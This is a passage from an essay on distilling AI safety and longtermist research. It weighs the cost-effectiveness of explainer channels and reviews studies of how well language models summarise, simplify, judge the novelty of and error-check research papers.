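Dividing the result by the cost gives quality-adjusted minutes per dollar. The cost includes the creator's time, even if nobody paid for it, because the creator could have spent it on something else. Advertising and sponsorship income counts as a saving.

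For example, Abramovitch estimated that people had watched Miles's own channel for 31.6 million minutes. He put the cost at $1 million, or about $100,000 a year for ten years, so each dollar bought 31.6 minutes. He gave the audience a score of 12, because it is technical and several people had told him that Miles was part of the reason they worked in AI safety. Fidelity is 1 by definition. If the message also scores 1, each dollar bought 31.6 × 12 = 379 quality-adjusted minutes.

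Abramovitch and Chen concluded that good channels produce around 150 to 300 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar. For comparison, they worked out what it would cost to buy attention directly:

| Method | Minutes per dollar |
|---|---|
| Paying people the average global wage, about $6 an hour, to watch | 10 |
| Paying YouTube to promote a video, at 3 cents for 15 seconds | 8 |
| A $8 million Super Bowl advertisement, seen by 120 million people for 30 seconds | 8, or 24 with an audience score of 3 |

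Most of the channels' large apparent advantage over bought attention comes from the quality scores. Miles's channel was about four times as cost-effective as promoted videos before any adjustment, and nearly 50 times afterwards. The figures for bought attention also leave out the cost of making something to show, which would widen the gap. The channel may well deserve much of its adjusted advantage, since people who look for a video are more interested than people waiting for an advertisement to end, but the adjustment reflects the evaluators' opinion of the audience, not a measurement.

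### Wrong data and disputed scores

Miles replied that the figures for his channel were badly wrong. He said his grants totaled only about $300,000 and the channel's watch time was 46.4 million minutes. The estimate had also left out his videos for Computerphile, a popular computer science channel, which added about 97 million minutes. By his reckoning, the calculation had understated his cost-effectiveness by a factor of 12.5 to 14.8, which would raise the estimate from 379 minutes per dollar to about 5,000.

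Chen answered that the $1 million was meant to cover the income Miles gave up as well as his grants. Another problem with the higher figure is that it counts the minutes people spent on Computerphile but not what Computerphile spent on production. A fair answer probably lies between the two, but even for the best-known channel in the field, two reasonable ways of counting can differ by more than a factor of 10.

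Michaël Trazzi, who makes the podcast The Inside View, had a more heated dispute with Abramovitch. The original estimate for his short TikTok clips was 18 minutes per dollar. Trazzi said it understated viewing time by a factor of 10 and that he had spent $8,000 worth of time, not $24,000. His numbers gave 389 minutes per dollar. Abramovitch accepted corrections to the data in general but not this cost. Trazzi had been posting for 13 weeks and was asking donors for $2,000 a week, which comes to $26,000. Trazzi recalculated with that figure and got 160.

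Trazzi at first called the 389 quality-adjusted, but the 160 is only viewing time divided by cost (4.15 million minutes for $26,000), and he compared both with the same 18. The 160 therefore still has to be multiplied by a quality score. Abramovitch gave the clips an overall score of 0.1, which would reduce it to 16, while Trazzi eventually settled on 1, which leaves it at 160. The two sides' results therefore differed tenfold because of quality scores alone, even after they had agreed on viewing time and cost.

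Abramovitch based his scores on his view that clips of other people's podcasts conveyed a message poorly and that viewers of short videos were a less valuable audience. Trazzi replied that most of the viewing time came from clips several minutes long and that 61% of the audience was over 35. Both made fair points, though each had a stake or a prior opinion. Trazzi first scored the clips' fidelity at 0.9, then halved it after another commenter said this was far too high for TikTok.

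The high score for Miles's audience is also based on thin evidence. Abramovitch asked about 50 people which AI safety YouTubers they watched, and all of them mentioned Miles first. Most were people Abramovitch met at a San Francisco venue and a regular social event. Trazzi suggested that Miles came to mind because he was the first in the field and appears on camera. Even if Miles has influenced an unusual number of researchers, it is unclear whether the right score is 12, 4 or 40.

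The best defence of the method is that anyone can copy the spreadsheet and enter their own scores. The formula showed Abramovitch and Trazzi that cost accounted for about a factor of 3 in their disagreement and quality for about a factor of 10. Otherwise, they would have had a vague argument about whether TikTok is any good. But a donor who copies only a single ranking from the spreadsheet can't change the scores or see how much each factor contributed.

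### Would the next dollar do as much?

The formula divides everything a channel has achieved by everything it has spent, but a donor wants to know what an extra dollar would achieve, which may be very different. Abramovitch acknowledged this but hoped the average would at least give channels something to aim at.

AI in Context's estimate depended on a single success, the *AI 2027* documentary. A team member warned readers to expect later videos to do less well, since a channel with one big success has probably had some luck. Doom Debates, a newer podcast, came near the bottom of the table. Its host argued that the method favours older channels because a young one has to spend money before it has an audience. Abramovitch refused to include growth forecasts because every creator would predict high growth. That was sensible for comparing past results, but a funder can't avoid forecasting growth.

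The list also leaves out channels that failed. One commenter from a grantmaking fund pointed out that an average over the survivors is a poor guide to the chances of someone thinking of starting a channel. If three out of four new channels find no audience and each costs as much as the one that succeeds, the return on funding new channels is a quarter of what the successful one achieves.

### What a minute of watching is worth

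A deeper objection is that nobody wants viewing time for its own sake. One commenter compared it to counting the mosquito nets a charity hands out instead of the malaria cases it prevents. The comparison is apt, but viewing time may be an even worse proxy, because researchers have measured how much nets reduce malaria, while the effect of a minute of video on what someone understands is unknown.

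The first minute someone spends on a new subject probably teaches them more than the hundredth, so Michael Dickens, another commenter, ranked the channels by views per dollar instead. Trazzi's TikTok account came first by a wide margin, with 217 views per dollar, and Miles's channel fell to 7. Abramovitch replied that people rarely act on a one-minute video and that the value of extra minutes declines only slightly. Drew Spartz, who makes longer videos, pointed out that advertisers pay 10 to 100 times as much per view for long videos as for short ones. This is decent evidence that long videos influence viewers more, though advertisers care about purchases rather than understanding.

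Trazzi (2025), in *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos*, proposed counting actions instead. The channel Siliconversations made a video solely to get viewers to write to their political representatives about AI. It led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, or at least one email for every 40 views. A film that Rational Animations made with the same campaign group had 1.4 million views but, as far as Trazzi could learn, produced far fewer emails. Trazzi suggested multiplying views by the share of viewers who act, as well as by the quality scores.

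This is clearly better than counting minutes for a campaign, but it could be worse for distillation. The Siliconversations video advertised that sending an email took 17 seconds, and a viewer can do that without understanding anything about the risk. Trazzi saw that counting immediate actions would also miss the effect of some videos, which are a first step towards a career change that takes years. He ended up recommending that people compare videos only with others that have the same purpose.

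Surveys are another option. The Existential Risk Observatory's founder reported that its articles had earned 254 minutes of reading per dollar, before any adjustment for quality, and had changed about 1.8 million minds. If 22% of readers changed their minds, the articles had about 8.2 million readers. The founder assumed that people spent 57 seconds on a short article and 123 seconds on a long one, so total reading time was between 8 and 17 million minutes. At 254 minutes per dollar, each changed mind cost about 2 to 4 cents.

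Hardly anything in public communication is that cheap. The most likely explanation is that the readership estimate is too high, as the founder acknowledged. The estimate came mostly from circulation figures, and many people who receive a newspaper don't read every article in it. People who agree to read an article for a survey may also pay more attention than someone reading it on a train. But even if the true cost were 50 times higher, it would be only a dollar or two. Cost per changed mind is at least the right kind of measure, though it would be more useful to distillers if the survey tested understanding.

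One commenter, who makes interactive training videos, argued that measuring what viewers learn is technically easy, because viewers of an interactive video have to answer questions as they watch. The commenter said that in a trial of one such course, on resuscitation, people performed 29% better six months later than those taught face to face. YouTube shows creators how long people watched and whether they commented, but an organisation can ask a sample of viewers three questions on its own website.

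### The comparison nobody has made

The experiments show that short, clear presentations can help officials judge a programme's value, form an opinion and sometimes adopt a policy. The cost estimates show how cheaply a video can hold someone's attention. For longtermist research, no study has tested whether people who read a summary make better decisions than people who read nothing or people who read the original.

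The difficulty is partly that nobody knows which decisions are right. No one can check whether a grant reduced the probability of extinction in the way a mayor can check whether tax receipts went up. Researchers could avoid this problem by testing whether readers' decisions follow from what they have read. Thorstad's argument about extinction risk would suit such a test. A reader who understands it should value a proportional cut in this century's risk more after learning that later centuries will be very safe, but not after learning that the risk is high and will never fall. These answers don't depend on whether Thorstad is right about the world, and someone who picked up only the general message would probably get them wrong.

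Such a trial would need at least three groups: one given the original paper, one given a summary, and one given something unrelated. It should count everyone who was given the paper, including those who stopped reading early, because people don't finish most papers. It should also test people again some months later. Beynon and colleagues calculated that comparing two groups of 200 can detect a fairly small difference, about 0.3 standard deviations. Three groups of that size would require 600 people. If half dropped out, as in the nutrition trial, the researchers would have to recruit 1,200, and if only 1% of those invited agreed to take part, they would have to invite 120,000. Paying participants would reduce those numbers considerably.

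The nutrition trial had a grant of £28,500, which excluded much of the researchers' time. Beynon and colleagues didn't recommend a trial for every brief, and a small organisation could hardly afford one. But several organisations could share the cost of a single trial and apply what they learned to hundreds of summaries.

The trial should measure confidence as well as accuracy. Vivalt and Coville's simulated reader became far too confident in a conclusion that was only slightly wrong, and a readable summary of a difficult paper could easily have the same effect. An organisation that tracked only downloads and viewing time would not detect this overconfidence.

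## How much of the work can language models do?

Anyone can now get a summary of a paper from a chatbot within seconds. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can attempt every part of a distiller's job, but they do some parts much better than others. For Thorstad's paper, the job included condensing the argument, rewording it plainly, answering readers' questions, finding an example and judging which conditions mattered. It could also have included catching the wrong figure in the draft.

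### Condensing a paper

In the best-known test of machine summaries, *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They looked for three ways a summary can broaden a finding: dropping a quantity so that the claim becomes a generic, changing the past tense to the present, and turning a description into advice. For example, one trial found that two weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for them. Peters and colleagues found that chatbots interpret generics more broadly than laypeople do, so models may also broaden a scientist's own generics.

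Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a broad claim. The table shows how many more of the summaries did, first with a simple request for a summary and then with an added instruction not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Model | Simple request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 69 | 73 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 45 | 60 |
| DeepSeek | 26 | 67 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11 | 4 |

The three worst models overgeneralised in 26 to 73% of cases, and asking them to be accurate made them overgeneralise more. Peters and Chin-Yee compare this to people who can't stop thinking of a pink elephant once someone tells them not to, but they didn't test that explanation. Summaries by Claude models did not differ significantly from the abstracts, but 40 of the 100 by Claude 3.7 Sonnet contained a broad claim, twice as many as the abstracts, so a larger sample might have shown a significant difference.

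For 100 medical articles, Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries with ones experts had written for doctors. The odds of a broad claim were 4.85 times as high in the machine summaries. If 40% of the experts' summaries contained a broad claim, for instance, about 76% of the machine summaries would, which is nearly twice as many, not five times. Experts writing for other experts are also a demanding comparison, and a university press office might do worse.

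In *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Grawitch objects that the study measures loosened wording, not whether anyone was misled. The objection is fair for a change of tense, which readers may hardly notice. It is less convincing for the dulaglutide summary, which omits the 26 weeks and adds a general claim about safety.

A more serious limitation is that, by late 2026, all ten models are old. Peters and Chin-Yee tested the newest of them in March 2025. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) tested seven more recent systems, which search for sources and write a report on them. For each main conclusion in a report, one program collected supporting passages from the cited documents and another looked for passages that limited or contradicted it. A language model then scored the conclusion from 1 (faithful) to 5. For every system and set of questions,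 at least 22% of conclusions scored 3 or more, meaning they were materially stronger or broader than the evidence. For Gemini Deep Research, the share was 85 to 93%.

These rates may be too high, because a human annotator agreed with only 62% of the cases the scoring model flagged. But one clear cause of the problem is that the systems often hadn't opened the documents they cited. OpenAI's Luna 5.6 opened 19% of them and Claude Sonnet 5 only 2%. For the rest, they relied on extracts from search results. Singha Roy and colleagues then had the two models write reports again, giving them the full documents, instructions to match each claim to the strength of its evidence, or both. The table gives the share of conclusions that scored 3 or more.

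| What the model had | Luna 5.6 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Web search only | 29% | 61% |
| Web search and instructions | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents and instructions | 12% | 25% |

Telling a model to be careful helps most when the model has the whole text. A distiller should therefore upload the paper rather than ask about it by title, and specify what being careful means, such as keeping the conditions attached to each finding.

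Telling a model to use only the source document reduces unsupported claims but does not eliminate them. In *Faithful by Design*, Williams (2026) gave three models this instruction and had them summarise the records of 200 clinical trials for doctors, patients and insurers. Unsupported claims were still the main fault. The summaries scored 1.55 for this fault on a scale from 1 (a clear violation) to 3 (fully faithful), though the score comes from one person who marked 51 outputs. Supplying related research papers as background helped very little, raising the share of sentences supported by the trial record by 1.3 percentage points on an automatic measure.

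### Putting it in plainer words

The evidence on readability seems contradictory at first. *Not too long do read* (Lyu and Ke, 2025) had five open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) summarise about 35,000 biomedical abstracts in roughly a sentence each. By a standard formula, researchers' own summaries of the same papers required about 15 years of schooling to read, the abstracts 16, and the models' summaries between 18 and 24. The models also reused more of the abstracts' wording than the researchers did, and four of the five far exceeded the suggested length.

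*A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries* (Im and Färber, 2026) reports a much better result from GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. Im and Färber asked it to rewrite summaries of computer science papers for people outside the field, then showed both versions to readers from other sciences. In 73 of 92 comparisons, the readers found the simplified version easier to understand. The most likely reason for the difference is that Im and Färber explicitly asked for simple language, while Lyu and Ke supplied examples of short summaries that researchers had written.

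When a language model simplifies wording, it can change the meaning. In one original, "correctness" had no intuitively clear meaning for machine translation, but the model wrote that the idea was "not easy to understand". It also changed an "arbitrary threshold" to a "chosen limit", which removed the admission that the number had no special justification. Experts later revised 47 of the summaries, with instructions to preserve necessary technical terms and the strength of each claim. Their versions scored as slightly harder to read than the model's. That seems an acceptable trade-off, although nobody tested whether readers understood the revised versions better.

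Readers can't easily tell which summaries need such a check. In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) showed 69 people with training in machine learning three versions of research abstracts: the human-written original, one that a model wrote from the full paper, and the original after the same model edited it. The readers could not reliably tell them apart, but their beliefs about how a text was written affected how much they trusted it. They rated the edited versions highest and the fully machine-written ones lowest. The study used a small, old model, so the low rating may no longer hold. The result suggests that a person can write the first draft and have a model polish it, the reverse of Im and Färber's order.

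### Follow-up questions and new examples

Readers who get stuck on a static summary can't ask it questions. *RELAY* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested an interactive alternative on 50 people without medical training. Each person first read three plain-language summaries of medical reviews, written by experts. For three other reviews, they asked a chatbot at least three questions, and it then wrote a summary based on what they had asked. The average comprehension score was 9.0 with the experts' summaries and 9.8 with the chatbot. With the chatbot, 27 people did better and 13 did worse. Some of the gain may be practice, because everyone read the experts' summaries first. The study also can't separate the effect of asking questions from the effect of the personal summary.

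Readers' ratings of a summary barely correlated with how well they understood it. An organisation that only asks people whether they liked its chatbot will therefore learn little about whether the chatbot helps them understand.

In a separate test, Chan and colleagues personalised the explanations by giving models the readers' survey profiles. GPT-5.2 then covered 55% of the extra explanations readers had wanted, up from 33%. But the share of its added explanatory claims that a search of the medical literature could confirm fell from 64% to 51%. Some of the unconfirmed claims may be true, but the beginners who need the explanations are the least able to check them.

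There is much less evidence on whether models can find a good new example. Chan and colleagues mention earlier work on a tool for personalised analogies, but that work looked mainly at what users liked and how they used the tool. A model can produce ten analogies in a minute, so the harder job is to reject the bad ones. Suppose a model explained the value of reducing extinction risk by saying that a seat belt is worth more on a dangerous road. The analogy is memorable, but it supports the view that Thorstad argues against, because it describes a single journey and not a danger that returns every day. Only someone who understood Thorstad's paper would see why its example of a dangerous weekend is better. None of these studies tested the most ambitious kind of distillation that Olah and Carter describe, which is finding a better notation or a new way of thinking about an idea.

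### Judging what matters

Part of judging a paper is seeing what it adds to earlier work. Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, took 40 research questions from papers newly accepted at a conference on language models. Zyskind kept those papers out of the models' search results, so the correct answer was always that nobody had studied the question. Asked for a yes or no, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was right about 98% of the questions. In ordinary answers, it plainly said that nobody had studied the question in only 8% of cases. It usually hedged, for example by calling a question open while describing earlier work as having mostly answered it.

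For all six leading systems, direct judgments and ordinary answers differed by at least 30 percentage points. Among 22 models, the more capable ones judged better but tended to have larger gaps, so waiting for a better model may not help. The ordinary answers also exaggerated what earlier papers had shown. Of 43 claims that a paper nearly answered the question, 34 were wrong. When Zyskind had the models check those papers separately, they rejected 31 of the 34 wrong claims.

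The models could therefore make the judgment a distiller needs, but their prose obscured it. Telling them to begin with their verdict helped only a little, because the rest of the answer still made the question sound partly settled. A fixed template worked much better, raising Astra's share of plain answers from 8% to 95%. It stated the model's separate verdict first, then used the model's own checks to explain what the closest paper had left unanswered.

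Novelty is only part of what makes a paper worth reading, and it is the easier part to test. A new result may be trivial, or matter only to people working on one method. Whether a paper should change what a funder does depends on the funder's aims and existing beliefs, which a model can't take into account unless someone supplies them.

### Spotting errors in the original

Models are already useful proofreaders. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), a researcher planted 100 errors in papers, and a group of general-purpose models together caught 91. The leading models cost about four cents per error caught, compared with $8.77 for Refine, a commercial reviewing tool. The choice of model matters a great deal. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), three leading models with the same instructions differed by about 50 percentage points in the share of 357 planted errors they detected.

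Real errors are harder to find than planted ones. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) tested automatic checkers on mathematics papers whose authors later corrected a mistake. Even with eight attempts, the checkers missed roughly 40% of these mistakes and flagged several other passages in each paper. Some of those passages may contain undisclosed errors, but a distiller would have to investigate each one to find out.

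Weaker models can raise so many false alarms that they are useless for finding errors in papers. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026), three open-weight models reported "clear errors" in most of the published articles they read, and one reported them in almost all. Larger models are better at judging how strong a study is. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), GPT-5 models came closest to the experts, but the smallest, GPT-5 Nano, sometimes misread technical terms and so marked papers down.

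False alarms matter less when they are quick to check. If a model had flagged the figure of 160 centuries in Thorstad's draft, Harris could have checked it against the formula within a minute. A false alarm about a step in a long proof could take days to resolve.

### Machine summaries in the existential-risk community

A person wrote *EA and LW Forums Weekly Summary 21 Aug 27 Aug 22* (2022), a digest of the week's posts on the EA Forum and LessWrong. They had begun the digest as an assistant at the research organisation Rethink Priorities. They considered posts with more than 40 points from readers' votes, picked those relevant to one researcher's work, and left out technical AI posts because they lacked the background knowledge. A later digest, *GPT Powered EA LW Weekly Summary*, used a language model instead and cost about $5.

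The automatic tool that summarised Harris's post on Thorstad now covers EA Forum posts on subjects from animal welfare to AI consciousness. It never has to skip a post for lack of background knowledge, though it may not handle every subject well. It helps that its summaries usually attribute claims to the author instead of stating them as facts, and that they include an invitation for readers to point out mistakes.

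The Forum team did not monitor SummaryBot V2, an experimental version. It summarised an apparent joke as if it were serious, reporting that an organisation called Pivotal had trademarked the word "pivotal" and would correct anyone who used a synonym. A reader who saw only the summary could have believed it.

AISafety.info offers a chatbot alongside its written answers. *How does the Stampy chatbot work?* explains that the bot searches a curated collection of articles and posts for relevant snippets, has a language model summarise them, and shows the answer with links to its sources. The page warns that the bot will sometimes make things up and advises readers to check those links. *AI Safety Chatbot* describes a process for regularly adding new articles and says the bot's builders hope both newcomers and researchers will use it. The links are a good safeguard for researchers, who can judge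 a source, but are less useful to newcomers. Because the model receives only snippets, it may also miss a condition that appears elsewhere in an article, a risk that Singha Roy and colleagues identified.

LongtermWiki relies on language models the most, because they write the whole site. According to its creator, a basic page costs about $3 to $6 and a better one perhaps $10 to $30. The site's home page listed 641 pages in February 2026. Even at $30 each, they would have cost less than $20,000 in total. Each page would also have cost less than a tenth as much as an answer from AISafety.info's fellowships.

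The comparison leaves out accuracy, which matters a great deal for LongtermWiki because its stated purpose is to help funders, researchers and policymakers decide where the next dollar or hour of research should go. Its creator warns that any percentage or grade without a citation may be a guess by the model. A funder who missed that warning could mistake a guess for a researched estimate. The site does score its pages for quality, and its pages on LessWrong and on a database of AI risks received 44 and 40 out of 100. Its planners wanted one person to be responsible for the result, even with models doing the writing. They had studied earlier reference sites, including AISafety.info, and concluded that a single editorial owner is "essential" and that paid contributors work better than volunteers alone.

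### Are human distillers still needed?

There is a good case that organisations should stop writing most static summaries. A reader can have a language model summarise a paper that came out yesterday, choose how technical the summary should be, and ask about anything unclear, all at almost no cost. Times Higher Education's *New chatbot 'outperforms PhDs on literature reviews'* (2026) reports a *Nature* study in which experts preferred literature reviews by the model OpenScholar to those by PhD students and postdocs. The model produced each review for less than a penny. If a summary on demand is nearly as good as a distiller's, few organisations can justify paying someone to spend a week writing one.

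The opposing argument is that easily generated summaries make checked ones more valuable. Olah and Carter's argument about explaining also applies to checking. If comparing a summary with the original paper takes two hours, 100 readers who each generate their own summary need 200 hours to check them all, and most won't bother. An organisation that publishes one summary can check it once for everybody. Readers' corrections also accumulate on a public page. Later readers can still see Larks's objection to Harris's summary, but they wouldn't have known about the fault if Larks had found it in a private chat.

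Models can do some of this checking too, as Zyskind's results show, so a distiller's advantage in accuracy will probably shrink. But in that study the models caught their mistakes only when Zyskind had them check each paper separately, and few readers will do that for every summary. An organisation can build the checks into its process once. Part of a distiller's job may then be to design that process and investigate the passages it flags.

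Topos Institute argued in 2025 that explanations were not keeping pace with research, and called for "cognitive compilers", tools that translate technical work into more accessible forms. Language models are an obvious candidate. They are best suited to reducing what Olah and Carter call noise, but they may also add to it, because they make papers easier to write as well as to summarise.

Summaries on demand also require readers to know what to ask for, and better accuracy would not change that. Someone who has never heard of the time of perils won't ask a chatbot whether Thorstad's argument depends on it, and a funder won't request a summary of a paper they don't know exists. Somebody has to decide which ideas deserve attention and in what order newcomers should read about them. Rohin Shah did this for alignment researchers with the Alignment Newsletter, and readers could see whose judgment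 they were relying on.

Researchers would also learn less if they left all their explaining to models. A model could have produced the Dovetail fellows' explainers in minutes, but reading them would have taught the fellows much less than writing them did.
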